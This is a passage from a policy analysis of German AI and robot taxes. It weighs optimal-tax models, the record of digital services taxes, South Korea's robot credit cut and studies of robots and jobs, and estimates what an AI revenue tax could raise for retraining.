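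The remedy is a tax that delays some automation. In a version of the model that matches American wages in routine occupations since 1980, the tax starts at about 5 percent of the investment, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Automation then takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, compared with 16 years without the tax. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80 percent of consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, for a total gain of 0.20 percent. A 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi put the total gain at 4 percent, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than the mechanism.

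Beraja and Zorzi also tested a case meant to resemble AI software, in which the investment wears out at 20 percent a year instead of 10. The gain hardly changed, at 0.19 percent. It was larger in simulations where the wage gap opened faster than it did in the past, which is what Gates expects of AI. They don't conclude that governments must impose a net tax on automation. Where a tax system favors machines, temporarily reducing that advantage would have the same effect.

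### How much reason remains if displaced workers are compensated

If the help Wildberger has in mind were good enough, none of the four models would support Gates's case for slowing automation at all.

| Model | What the tax makes up for | Best tax on the machine's price | What would make the tax unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Weak support for routine workers who can't change occupation | 5.1% at first, zero after 30 years | Payments according to occupation, whatever the person earns |
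| Thuemmel | An income tax that can't tell occupations apart | Small, or a subsidy | A better income tax, for nearly all of the gain |
| Costinot and Werning | Wage gaps that are costly to narrow through the income tax | 1% to 3.7%, falling later | Payments or wage taxes set separately for each kind of worker |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Lost pay at a time when workers can't borrow | 5% to 7%, about zero by year 25 | Transfers early and large enough that nobody needs to borrow |

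The policy in the last column would require a lot of welfare spending. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the US government would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation $19,116, about three and a half months of average pay, to provide the same benefit as the tax. Paying all such workers would cost roughly $1.1 trillion, compared with $27.6 billion on the same basis for the American program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

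The total is large because it includes payments to more than half of the workforce, including many people who would keep their jobs at lower wages. Germany would need much less if it helped only those who lose their jobs. Nahles's forecast implies 53,000 such people a year, and paying each of them €19,000 would cost about €1 billion, although people who become unemployed usually lose more than the average worker in the model.

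Germany also has a stronger safety net. In the model, unemployment benefits are 40 percent of former pay, while German benefits are 60 percent of the last net wage, or 67 percent for parents, usually for up to a year. That should leave fewer displaced workers short of cash and weaken the case for slowing automation, although the 2022 draft still found important gains from doing so even with generous social insurance.

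Retraining matters even more in the model of Rebelo and colleagues, because the tax there is meant only to help workers who can't change occupation. If a 45-year-old bank clerk could become an electrician in two years, the reason to tax robots to help that clerk would last two years instead of twenty. In a version of the model where policy doesn't affect the number of people in each occupation, the best tax is higher and fades only gradually. Programs like the one Wildberger wants to fund would therefore achieve most of the tax's purpose if they work. Beraja and Zorzi note that such programs often have mixed results.

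A tax on machines can still help people whom a compensation office couldn't identify. It raises demand for all workers whose jobs machines could do, including applicants who would otherwise never have been hired and so couldn't claim to have lost a job. It therefore addresses Prien's worry about young people better than a retraining voucher does.

On this evidence, Wildberger's aim deserves most of the money and attention. The evidence also supports Gates's wish to slow replacement "a little", but only through a tax in the low single digits for one or two decades, to cover what compensation misses. It doesn't support his 2017 idea of taxing a robot about as heavily as a worker, which in the example of the $10 robot meant adding $5 an hour, or 50 percent. That is at least seven times the highest rate in the table. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise treat an automation tax as a second-best measure.

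### Whether the models assume new work

None of the four models includes new kinds of jobs. In three of them, the safe jobs are existing ones that automation makes better paid. In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, robots eventually take over all routine tasks and everyone does non-routine work, which always earns 48 percent of the value of production. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers move into occupations that machines never enter. They lose 18 percent of their productivity when they move, but jobs are available there. Thuemmel's workers also choose among existing occupations.

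Costinot and Werning make no assumption about how much new work automation creates. Their wage estimates already reflect whatever new work appeared near American factories up to 2007, so applying them to AI means assuming that AI will create about as much.

All four models are therefore closer to Wildberger's forecast of enough jobs than to Gates's forecast of far fewer. People in them may earn little, but nobody looks for work for years without finding any. If AI also learns the non-routine tasks, workers can no longer move into them, and there would be no obvious time to end a tax meant to last until they have moved. The tax would also have little benefit, since its purpose in the models is to give workers time to move. Governments would then need a lasting way to give people an income.

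### Taxes when labor earns a smaller share

Gates argues that governments need a robot tax partly because displaced workers pay less income tax. Rebelo and colleagues reject this argument by name. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Revenue grows because the gains go largely to non-routine workers, who pay progressive income tax on them in the same country. If the gains went to the shareholders of American AI companies instead, Germany would lose the tax on the old wages and collect little on the new profits. Gates's argument would then be much stronger for Germany than for the United States.

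Korinek and Lockwood consider how to fund government if machines end up doing almost all valuable work. At first, they argue, the state could rely mainly on taxing consumption, because people would keep spending even if most of their income no longer came from wages. It could also vary rates between goods more freely than it does now, since it would worry less about discouraging work. Later, AI systems might run much of the economy by themselves and use a growing share of its output to expand. Taxes on what people consume would then miss most of the economy, and the state would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to managing a fishery, where taking more today leaves less to grow for tomorrow, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

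Two other models compare taxes on machines with broader ones. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) examines taxes on capital income, unskilled wages, automation equipment and consumption in a model of the American economy. After automation becomes more productive, the best robot tax in its main scenario is zero and the best tax on capital income is small. The four earlier models would mostly give the same long-run result. This model compares only long-run outcomes, so it can't show whether a temporary tax would help.

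In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer ask what workers would vote for. They find that if a majority can vote itself a partial basic income, the state's best policy is to permanently tax capital more heavily than labor. Because the money goes to all workers, whether or not a machine has replaced them, the tax does not end when the last displaced worker retires.

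### The efficiency objection and the value of work

Gates gives two answers to critics who call his tax inefficient. He replies that a richer society can tolerate some inefficiency, and he writes that the critics overlook what work means to people and to society beyond the pay. In a column for GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agrees with Gates that young workers suffer first and that AI erodes the wages that are taxed to fund the safety net, but he considers most of Gates's remedies wrong.

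The models leave out what Gates describes. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, people care only about what they consume. In the models of Rebelo and colleagues and of Costinot and Werning, every hour of work makes a person worse off, and only the pay makes up for it. Someone who loses a job and receives the same income from the state is therefore better off in those models, because they have more free time. Research on unemployment suggests otherwise. In 1998 the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used a long-running German survey and found that losing work reduced men's satisfaction with life by far more than the lost income could explain.

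Adding a benefit from having a job to a model would not be enough to justify a tax, because wages may already reflect part of that benefit. Someone who likes working will accept lower pay to keep a job, which makes them cheaper to employ compared with a machine. The model would also need a reason why wages don't adjust enough. A collective agreement might rule out the lower wage, or much of the benefit might go to people who have no say in the decision, such as the worker's children or neighbors. It would also need to include involuntary unemployment, which the four models leave out.

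Suppose a job provides the worker and others with benefits worth €3,000 a year beyond the pay, and neither the wage nor the employer's decision reflects them. The corrective tax on replacing the worker would be €3,000 a year, or about 7 percent of the price of an AI service that costs €3,500 a month. Such a modest value could double the tax rates in the models, but the tax would still be well below the cost of a worker.

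The model would then have to compare the tax with paying employers to hire. If having a job matters in itself, a hiring subsidy supports it directly, including for people who lost their jobs to imports or a recession, while a robot tax protects only those who compete with robots. The subsidy costs money and the tax raises some, so the choice also depends on how scarce public funds are. Retraining would do well in this comparison because it can lead to another job, while a basic income would do badly. Gates's 55-year-old construction worker is a hard case for both the subsidy and retraining, because a job in elder care might restore the income but not the satisfaction of the old job.

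His point about wealth is weaker than it sounds, because the inefficiency grows as machines improve. Keeping a $20-an-hour worker in place of a $10-an-hour robot costs society about $20,000 over a 2,000-hour work year. If the robot's cost falls to $2 an hour, that rises to $36,000. A much richer country might still want to pay that for some jobs, but it would choose them one by one, as Gates proposes for "Human Reserved" work, because a tax to save them all would have to exceed 900 percent.

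## What happened when governments tried similar taxes

As far as news coverage shows, no national government had introduced a tax specifically on AI revenue, tokens or robots by early December 2026. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that countries were eager to tax AI but had only vague proposals, because they struggled to define what they would tax. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported on an American bill to tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an AI revenue tax, a token tax and a robot tax among the options for American lawmakers. The International Monetary Fund wants tax systems to adapt to AI but proposes no special tax on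 it, according to *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026).

Virginia lawmakers approved a tax tied to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States, as Faivre and Cen note. Chicago taxes cloud computing in general, without singling out AI.

The evidence therefore has to come from related measures. Digital services taxes are the closest to Wildberger's idea. The best evidence on Gates's robot tax comes from governments that changed their tax breaks for machines.

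### What digital services taxes have raised

Since April 2020, Britain has charged a 2 percent digital services tax on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. A corporate group pays only if its revenue from these services exceeds £500 million worldwide and £25 million in Britain. Only 18 groups paid at first, according to *Positive findings by NAO regarding digital services tax implementation* (2022), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW.

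The UK's Digital Services Tax raised £380 million in 2021-22, £576 million in 2022-23, £678 million in 2023-24 and £808 million in 2024-25, according to the government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). The 2021-22 receipts were almost 40 percent higher than the official forecast of £275 million. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* puts the difference at 30 percent because it compares the forecast with the £358 million due for the tax's first year.

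The forecasters had allowed for companies avoiding the tax or misreporting their revenue, and the tax authority has found no avoidance or fraud. The pandemic also moved shopping and advertising online. Sarah Olney, of the parliamentary committee that checks public spending, took the surplus over the forecast as a warning. In IFC Review's *UK HMRC failing to scrutinise potential tax avoidance by big tech*, she asks how anyone can know whether companies are paying the right amount if the forecast was wrong. Her question is fair because the authority had no reliable estimate to compare its receipts with.

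The British figures suggest that a government can tax revenue, as Wildberger proposes. Setting up the tax cost the authority only £6.3 million, and receipts more than doubled in three years without a rate increase. They are still only about 0.1 percent of all the tax the authority collects.

| | United Kingdom | France | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Main services covered | Search, social media, marketplaces | Targeted advertising, marketplaces, sale of user data | Online advertising |
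| Revenue threshold, worldwide | £500 million | €750 million | €750 million |
| Revenue threshold, domestic | £25 million | €25 million | €25 million |
| Recent yearly yield | £808 million (2024-25) | roughly €750 million (2024) | roughly €120 million (2024) |

Governments can also overestimate revenue. France expected its tax to raise about €400 million in 2019, the first year, and collected less, although the yield has grown a good deal since then. Austria's tax has a higher rate than France's but a narrower base, and Austria is a smaller country.

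All three taxes were designed for businesses that earn money from advertising and commissions from sellers. They do not cover a monthly subscription to an AI model unless the provider also runs a covered service, such as a search engine. The same would be true of the 3 percent tax that António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed on 21 November 2026 to help fund the EU budget. It would apply to online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, and the European Commission expects it to raise about €5.9 billion a year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*. Wildberger's idea would need a new category of taxable service even if the EU adopted this plan.

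The British tax also lets a company whose operating margin on the taxed service is below 2.5 percent pay 80 percent of that margin instead of the normal 2 percent of revenue. A company with a 1 percent margin pays 0.8 percent of its revenue, and one making a loss pays nothing. This rule hardly matters for Google's search business, but it could matter a lot for AI. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. If Germany copied the British rule, AI companies that lost money on their German sales would owe no revenue tax.

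### Who bore the cost of the digital taxes

Google and Amazon soon raised their charges in response. In November 2020 Google added 2 percent to advertisers' bills for ads shown in Britain and 5 percent for ads shown in Austria, matching the tax rates. It later added 2 percent in France, where the tax is 3 percent. Amazon raised its fees for independent sellers by 3 percent in France in 2019 and by 2 percent in Britain in 2020. A British seller who had paid Amazon £15 on a £100 sale now paid £15.30.

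CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include both companies, says that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying. The UK government agrees that some companies passed on part of the cost, but it doesn't estimate how much in its review. According to the review, spending on online advertising in Britain rose from £23.5 billion in 2021 to more than £35 billion in 2024. The market therefore didn't collapse, but the government concedes that the growth isn't conclusive about the effect of the tax, since the market might have grown faster without it.

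The surcharges do not measure how much of the tax Google passes on to advertisers. Suppose an advertiser has a fixed budget of £1,000. With a 2 percent surcharge, about £980 goes on ads and £20 on the surcharge. Google sells most of its ads by auction, so if every advertiser kept to a fixed budget, bids would fall by about 2 percent and each advertiser would get as many clicks as before. Google would still take in £1,000 from this advertiser but keep only £980 after tax, so it would bear the whole tax even though every bill showed a surcharge.

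Advertisers who raised their budgets to cover the surcharge would bear it themselves. The pass-through lies somewhere between these cases, but the surcharge alone isn't enough to determine where. Amazon's fees are different because Amazon sets them directly, and sellers who depend on its marketplace have few alternatives.

AI companies mostly charge list prices, as Amazon does for its marketplace, so a surcharge on a German AI subscription would probably raise what the customer pays. But customers can change AI providers more easily than a seller can leave Amazon. The digital taxes show that large American companies are willing to add a charge for a single country, but not how many customers would accept one for AI.

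The British tax covers the fees Amazon earns from independent sellers but not Amazon's sales of its own stock. If Amazon passes the tax on to those sellers, its own goods gain an advantage over theirs. An AI revenue tax would similarly favor developers that sell finished services themselves.

### A French vote on charging by the gigabyte

Gates may want a fixed charge per token, and France has come close to testing a similar tax on internet traffic. On 30 October 2026 the National Assembly voted 11 to 10 to charge content providers 5.5 cents for every gigabyte they send to users in France. SecurityDog (2026) reports in *Frankreichs Abgeordnete stimmen für eine Gigabyte-Steuer, hauchdünn* that the Socialists who proposed the charge expect it to raise about €10 billion a year, more than ten times the yield of the French digital services tax. The government opposed it, and parliament can still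 change or delete it before the budget becomes law.

A tax on volume can take most of what a customer pays. If a customer pays €10 a month for a video service and watches 150 gigabytes of film, the gigabyte tax would come to €8.25. The proposal therefore caps the tax at 15 percent of a company's French revenue or 2 percent of its worldwide revenue. If the first limit applied, the company would owe €1.50 for this customer, and watching more films would no longer increase the tax, so it would have become a tax on revenue. A token tax with a similar cap would also become a revenue tax as token prices fell.

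Data volume is also a poor guide to who can afford to pay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France’s gigabyte tax would charge Netflix and Google €0.055 per GB* that VideoLAN, the non-profit behind the free VLC media player, says the tax would cost it over €1 million a year. Laurent Lhardit, who proposed the tax, told her that he fails "to see how a tax can be passed on", but Google's surcharges are a reason to doubt this.

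### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The European Parliament rejected a first step toward a robot tax on 16 February 2017, the day before Quartz published its interview with Gates. Mady Delvaux, who drafted the Parliament's report on robots, wanted the Parliament to consider making companies disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results, as a possible basis for taxes and social contributions. The Parliament adopted her report without that idea. The vote showed the level of political support but is not evidence of what such a tax would do. Bloomberg Government reports that seven years later Pasquale Tridico, a member of the Parliament, called for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he was unsure how.

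South Korea adopted a milder measure that commentators often call the first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy. Since 2002, companies had been able to subtract part of the price of new automated equipment from their tax bill. In 2017 the government decided to cut this credit, starting in 2018, from 5 to 3 percent of the price for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones. Small firms kept their 7 percent credit. According to *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion piece against the idea, some people saw the cut as the beginnings of a robot tax.

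An affected firm now paid $2,000 more in tax for every $100,000 it spent on automation, but the tax system still favored robots. Braun (2026) calculates in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* that a 3 percent credit and ordinary deductions together saved a company about $22,500 in today's money on a $100,000 investment. An immediate write-off of 40 percent, the American rate at the start of 2025, would have saved about $21,300 at the Korean tax rate.

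To evaluate the reform, Braun and four co-authors compared robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same industries in Japan, and found that Korean installations fell by 28 percent relative to Japanese ones. They also compared Korean firms that lost part of the credit with small firms that kept all of it. Investment as a share of total assets fell by about 3 percentage points more at the affected firms. This figure covers all long-lived assets, because the company accounts don't list robots separately.

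A 28 percent fall is very large for a price change of about 2 percent. Part of it may come from Japan, since the gap would also widen if Japanese companies bought more robots for unrelated reasons. However, the researchers also found fewer new robots in the Korean industries with more affected firms, so Japan is unlikely to explain the whole result. The Korean case therefore gives Gates some support, because even a small change in cost appears to have slowed robot purchases.

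The effect on jobs is much less certain. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only firms with easy access to money hired more people. Those firms also improved their sales and profits, which suggests that the old credit had led them to buy robots they didn't need. Firms short of money invested less and didn't hire anyone to make up for it.

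Braun also describes a separate study by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that employment rose by 3.8 percent in firms with yearly revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, roughly $45 million to $180 million. Earnings per worker fell. Another reform may have contributed, because in July 2018 South Korea began to limit the working week to 52 hours, starting with employers of at least 300 people. A company that has to shorten its employees' hours may need more employees and pay each one less overtime, which would produce similar results.

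Korean robots don't seem to have destroyed many jobs, which is another reason to doubt a large gain in jobs. A Bank of Korea paper covering 8,771 companies found that employment growth was about 2 percent lower in those that introduced robots, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. A tax that prevented 28 percent of such introductions would protect only about 0.6 percent of the jobs at the companies concerned. *The impact of robots on labor demand*, a study of Korean job vacancies, finds that robots reduced demand for factory and routine work but not total local demand for labor.

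The reform is also little help in estimating how much revenue a robot tax would raise. Companies claimed credits worth about $430 million in 2019, so the government was still subsidizing robots, though less than before, and wasn't earning anything from them. A real robot tax would have to cover robots bought without a credit as well, and only about a quarter of large Korean firms claimed this one.

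### When governments made machines cheaper

The best-known study of subsidies for machines found that they helped workers, the opposite of what we would expect if taxing machines protects workers. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett, Ohrn, Roberts and Suárez Serrato (2021) used confidential census data on individual American factories from 1997 to 2011 to study the faster write-offs that Congress began to allow in 2001.

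The immediate write-off was worth more for machines that firms would otherwise deduct over a longer period. It saved about €2,700 on a €100,000 robot normally deducted over five years, and would save about €8,200 on a machine normally deducted over fifteen. Industries with long-lived equipment therefore gained much more from the new rules, so the economists compared their plants with plants in other industries before and after the change.

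At the plants that gained most, investment rose about 16 percent and employment about 8 percent relative to the others. Productivity did not improve, and average pay fell slightly, partly because the plants hired more young and less educated workers. Cheaper machines can replace workers, but they also lower the cost of production, so a plant can sell more. If a factory needs 3 percent fewer workers for each product but makes 11 percent more products, its workforce grows by nearly 8 percent. The economists estimate that this growth in production outweighed any replacement of workers.

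If the plants that gained most from the tax break took orders from other factories, some of their new jobs came at the expense of jobs elsewhere. Both the jobs gained and the jobs lost would then make the tax break look more effective in the comparison. The 8 percent increase at these plants therefore doesn't mean that a tax on machines would eliminate 8 percent of factory jobs nationwide.

Evidence from other countries offers partial support. According to research that Braun cites, Finnish companies that received subsidies for new technology used it mainly to make new kinds of products and did not replace the workers who made the old ones. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) shows that a Japanese tax credit led eligible firms to use more robots. The same three economists had earlier found that cheaper robots raised employment in Japanese industries between 1978 and 2017.

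Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (2021). They compared American states that let small companies write off different amounts of equipment at once. Where the rules were more generous, companies bought more computers, hired more skilled workers and cut routine-task jobs. Both American studies could be right, because a computer system can take over all of a clerk's work, while a new production line rarely takes over a worker's whole job. Office AI is more like a computer system than a production line.

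The kind of equipment a tax break covers probably also matters. The American write-off applies to nearly all equipment, including lathes and delivery trucks that need an operator, while the Korean credit applied only to automation. This would explain why subsidizing machines in general raised employment in American factories, while reducing a subsidy for automation also raised it in some Korean firms. It would also be a reason not to address Gates's complaint about the write-off by abolishing it for all machines, since that could stop factories from buying equipment that creates jobs. A tax on robots alone would at least not apply to lathes and trucks.

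Either kind of tax could hurt some companies much more than others. Braun cites American evidence that firms short of money react 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly to faster write-offs as other firms. In Korea, too, firms short of money were the ones that cut investment without hiring.

### Robots and German workers

Germany uses more industrial robots per worker than almost any other country. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner (2021) compared German regions whose industries installed many robots between 1994 and 2014 with regions whose industries installed few. In an earlier version, they estimated that each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, or 275,000 in all. New service jobs largely offset these losses, according to the summary in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*.

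Few of the factory workers lost their jobs to the robots. Many moved to different tasks in the same plant, often better ones. The factories reduced their workforce mainly by hiring fewer young people, and more young people went to university instead of starting vocational training.

This history supports Wildberger's approach more than Gates's. German companies adopted robots quickly and without a robot tax, and most of their workers adapted. Works councils and strict rules on dismissal probably helped, since an employer who can't easily dismiss a welder has good reason to retrain one. But a program for workers who need a new occupation would have done little for the young people the factories never hired.

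The adjustment was also slower than the one Germany may now face. A loss of 275,000 jobs over 20 years comes to fewer than 14,000 a year. Nahles's forecast for AI implies nearly four times that rate, and Gates expects the change to be even faster.

### From factory robots to office AI

When robots reduced factory employment, German workers could find jobs in offices, shops and care. AI affects office work first, so offices may now need fewer workers too. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, still expects a positive net effect on jobs. But she says many of the new jobs will be in low-paid services, and that young people who would once have gone into routine professional work may end up serving coffee (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Many people could therefore be worse off even if every lost job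 is replaced.

Companies can also adopt AI faster than robots. A factory has to buy a robot, install it and often rebuild the production line around it, while an insurer can give a thousand employees access to an AI service within days. Studies of tax breaks on long-lived machines may therefore be of little use in predicting how companies would react to a tax on AI.

Early research on AI itself gives mixed results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had spread widely in these occupations, which included software developers, customer service staff and legal professionals. Still, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects above about 1 percent.

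Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from the largest American payroll company in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for problems at individual companies, so a general crisis at technology firms can't easily explain the gap, but it can't fully separate AI from other changes that affected the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

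The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headlines. The Danish study measured whether using chatbots changed the pay and hours of people in an occupation, and young people are a small part of most occupations. If a company kept its experienced programmers and stopped hiring graduates, the change would show up clearly in the American data but hardly affect the Danish averages. Denmark and the United States also differ in how easily employers can dismiss people.

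Both studies describe AI up to about mid-2025, when most office workers used it through a chatbot and checked the answers themselves. Agents that carry out whole tasks have spread since then, so the effects in 2026 could be larger than the Danish result. The Bank of Korea paper, which found that AI created some jobs, dates from 2024 and has the same weakness.

The American pattern nevertheless resembles what Dauth and colleagues found in German factories, where experienced workers kept their jobs and young people found fewer openings. If the American pattern continues, both a tax and a training program would have to work by influencing hiring.

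## How much money a German AI tax could raise and what retraining achieves

A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise less than €100 million in Germany in 2026, based on the narrowest and best-documented estimate of those sales. The real tax base is probably larger, but nobody has published a sound figure for everything such a tax might cover, partly because Wildberger never said what he would include.

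### AI sales in Germany

The closest figure comes from *Halbjahres-Konjunktur in der Digitalbranche 2026* (2026), a market report by the digital industry association Bitkom. Bitkom expects German sales of AI platforms to grow by 75.8 percent in 2026, to €3.1 billion, which implies about €1.76 billion in 2025. In market research, "AI platforms" usually means software for building and running AI models and applications. Bitkom notes that this is only part of the AI business, since AI also drives sales of other software, services and infrastructure.

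Even this narrow category is hard to measure. Bitkom had earlier forecast AI platform sales of €4.1 billion for 2026, up 61 percent, according to Particle.news' *Bitkom Sees Germany's ITK Market Reaching €245 Billion in 2026*. That implies about €2.55 billion for 2025, which the later forecast lowered by almost a third. The analysts probably got better data or changed what they count.

A rough check suggests that €3.1 billion is too low for all AI sales. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Germany accounts for about 4 percent of world spending on IT and telecommunications, according to Bitkom. If it also accounted for 4 percent of Anthropic's sales, German customers would pay the company about $2.7 billion a year. Germany's share of AI spending may well be smaller, but even half that amount would be hard to reconcile with a €3.1 billion market that OpenAI, Google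 and Microsoft also serve.

A July study by the internet industry association eco (2026) puts German revenue from AI-supported product innovations at more than €120 billion, but this and the other much larger figures in circulation do not measure the sales an AI tax would cover. Such a total could include the full price of a car with an AI braking assistant, as well as exports, which a tax on sales to German customers would not reach.

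The government's Hightech Agenda Deutschland cites estimates of Germany's AI market potential that range from €53 billion by 2032 to €440 billion of value added in 2034. Of the €440 billion, €330 billion is higher productivity, which an AI revenue tax would not apply to.

### The yield at three rates

The two assumptions are the weak and strong reactions from the earlier example, in which each percentage point of tax reduces taxed sales by 0.5 percent or by 5 percent. On sales of €3.1 billion, a 3 percent tax would then raise

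$$3.1\text{ billion} \times 0.985 \times 0.03 \approx 92\text{ million euros}$$

with the weak reaction, and

$$3.1\text{ billion} \times 0.85 \times 0.03 \approx 79\text{ million euros}$$

with the strong one. The next table applies the same calculation to other bases. The lower figure in each range assumes the strong reaction.

| Taxed sales | 3% tax | 5% tax | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each €1 billion | €26–30 million | €38–49 million | €50–95 million |
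| AI platforms in 2025, €1.76 billion | €45–52 million | €66–86 million | €88–167 million |
| AI platforms in 2026, €3.1 billion | €79–92 million | €116–151 million | €155–295 million |
| AI platforms in 2026, earlier forecast of €4.1 billion | €105–121 million | €154–200 million | €205–390 million |
| All AI sales, if they came to €10 billion (invented) | €255–296 million | €375–488 million | €500–950 million |
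| eco's AI-supported products, €120 billion | €3.1–3.5 billion | €4.5–5.9 billion | €6–11.4 billion |

The revenue depends far more on what is taxed than on the rate or the reaction to the tax. A 3 percent tax on eco's total would raise at least ten times as much as a 10 percent tax on AI platforms, but it would fall mostly on cars, machines and other goods. There is no direct evidence yet on which reaction is more realistic.

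The state would also keep less than the table shows. If sellers passed the whole €92 million on to German companies, those companies would deduct it as a cost and pay roughly €28 million less in profit tax. That would leave about €64 million, roughly half of what Austria's digital tax raises.

Revenue from the tax could grow quickly. In a Bitkom (2026) survey of 604 German companies with at least 20 employees, 41 percent used AI, up from 17 percent a year earlier. If AI platform sales kept growing by 75.8 percent a year, they would reach €9.6 billion in 2028, and a 3 percent tax would raise between €244 million and €283 million. Few markets grow this fast for long, and falling prices could hold back sales.

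### The employment agency's budget

Germany's Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) pays for most retraining of unemployed people. It gets most of its money from contributions on wages, and federal loans cover its deficits. In its *BA-Haushalt 2027* (2026), the agency plans to spend €58.8 billion in 2027, including €4.2 billion on further training. It expects slightly lower figures for 2026, except for the deficit.

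| Agency figure for 2026 | Amount | Share a 3% tax would cover (€92 million) | Share a 10% tax would cover (€295 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | about €4.0 billion | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Deficit | up to €9.0 billion | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Total spending | about €58.2 billion | 0.16% | 0.5% |

The agency spends €92 million in about 14 hours. A 3 percent tax would need about €142 billion of taxed sales to pay for all the further training planned for 2027, more than twice the total software sales Bitkom expects in Germany this year.

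A small sum could still pay for a useful program if the law allows the government to reserve it for retraining. But the agency expects to owe the federal government up to €18.7 billion by the end of 2027, and it is already cutting costs. If the finance ministry used the new tax to pay for courses the agency would have funded anyway, no additional workers would be retrained.

### One lost job at €3,000 a month

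At Cornelißen's figure of 42 percent, social contributions on a monthly wage of €3,000 come to €1,260, or €15,120 a year. If the job disappears and the worker finds no other, the state needs the following AI sales to raise the same amount:

| Tax rate | Taxed AI sales needed per lost job |
|---|---|
| 3% | €504,000 a year |
| 5% | €302,400 a year |
| 10% | €151,200 a year |

The AI service that replaced the office worker in the earlier example cost €3,500 a month, or €42,000 a year. A 3 percent tax on that bill would raise €1,260 a year, which equals one month of the contributions the state lost when the worker was replaced. Recovering the full year's contributions would take a 36 percent tax. This supports the experts in Kipper's report who doubted that an AI tax could rescue the welfare state.

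The tax recovers even less when AI is cheap, while ordinary profit tax recovers more. The employer in the example used to pay €3,630 a month for the worker, including contributions. If the employer keeps the whole saving as profit and pays 30 percent tax on it, the state collects the following amounts each year:

| Monthly price of the AI service | 3% AI tax | Profit tax on the saving | Together |
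|---|---|---|---|
| €3,500 | €1,260 | €468 | €1,728 |
| €1,000 | €360 | €9,468 | €9,828 |

This is the best argument for Wildberger's later position that growth and existing taxes can pay for the transition. It holds only if a profitable company in Germany keeps the saving. If competition forces the employer to lower prices, customers get the money instead. The profit tax also goes to the federal, state and local governments, while the pension and health funds bear most of the lost contributions.

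A permanent loss of €15,120 a year is the worst case. Lower pension contributions also lead to smaller pensions later, which saves the pension fund some money in the long run. Most people find other work, and someone who returns to the same pay after six months costs the funds a total of €7,560. Each month by which a retraining program shortens the job search is worth €1,260 in contributions, as much as a 3 percent tax on the AI service raises in a year. The value of the tax therefore depends heavily on whether retraining works.

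### How Germany pays for retraining

An unemployed person can get a training voucher from the agency, which pays for the course, travel and child care. Unemployment benefit continues during the course. Since July 2023, people training for a full vocational qualification have also received an extra €150 a month, plus €1,000 for passing an intermediate exam and €1,500 for passing the final one. A full retraining for a new occupation, called an *Umschulung*, usually takes two years, about a third less than a normal apprenticeship.

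In 2025 the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, Germany's federal employment agency, spent €3.30 billion on courses and €1.64 billion on unemployment benefit for people attending them, according to its *Finanzentwicklung in der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2026). Together that was 9.5 percent of its spending. Ordinary unemployment benefit took 51 percent and administration 22 percent, according to Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Struktur der Ausgaben aus dem Haushalt der Bundesagentur für Arbeit 2025*. Course spending rose by a third in a year, partly because the agency took over training for people on basic income support, which local job centers had previously funded.

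Employees can train before they lose their jobs. The Federal Employment Agency pays the full course fees for firms with fewer than 50 employees and a quarter of the fees for firms with 500 or more, and it subsidizes wages during the course. The *Qualifizierungsgeld*, introduced in April 2024, replaces 60 or 67 percent of the net wage that workers lose while training, the same rates as unemployment benefit. The agency pays this benefit, and the employer pays for the course. A single person earning €3,000 gross a month would get about €1,250.

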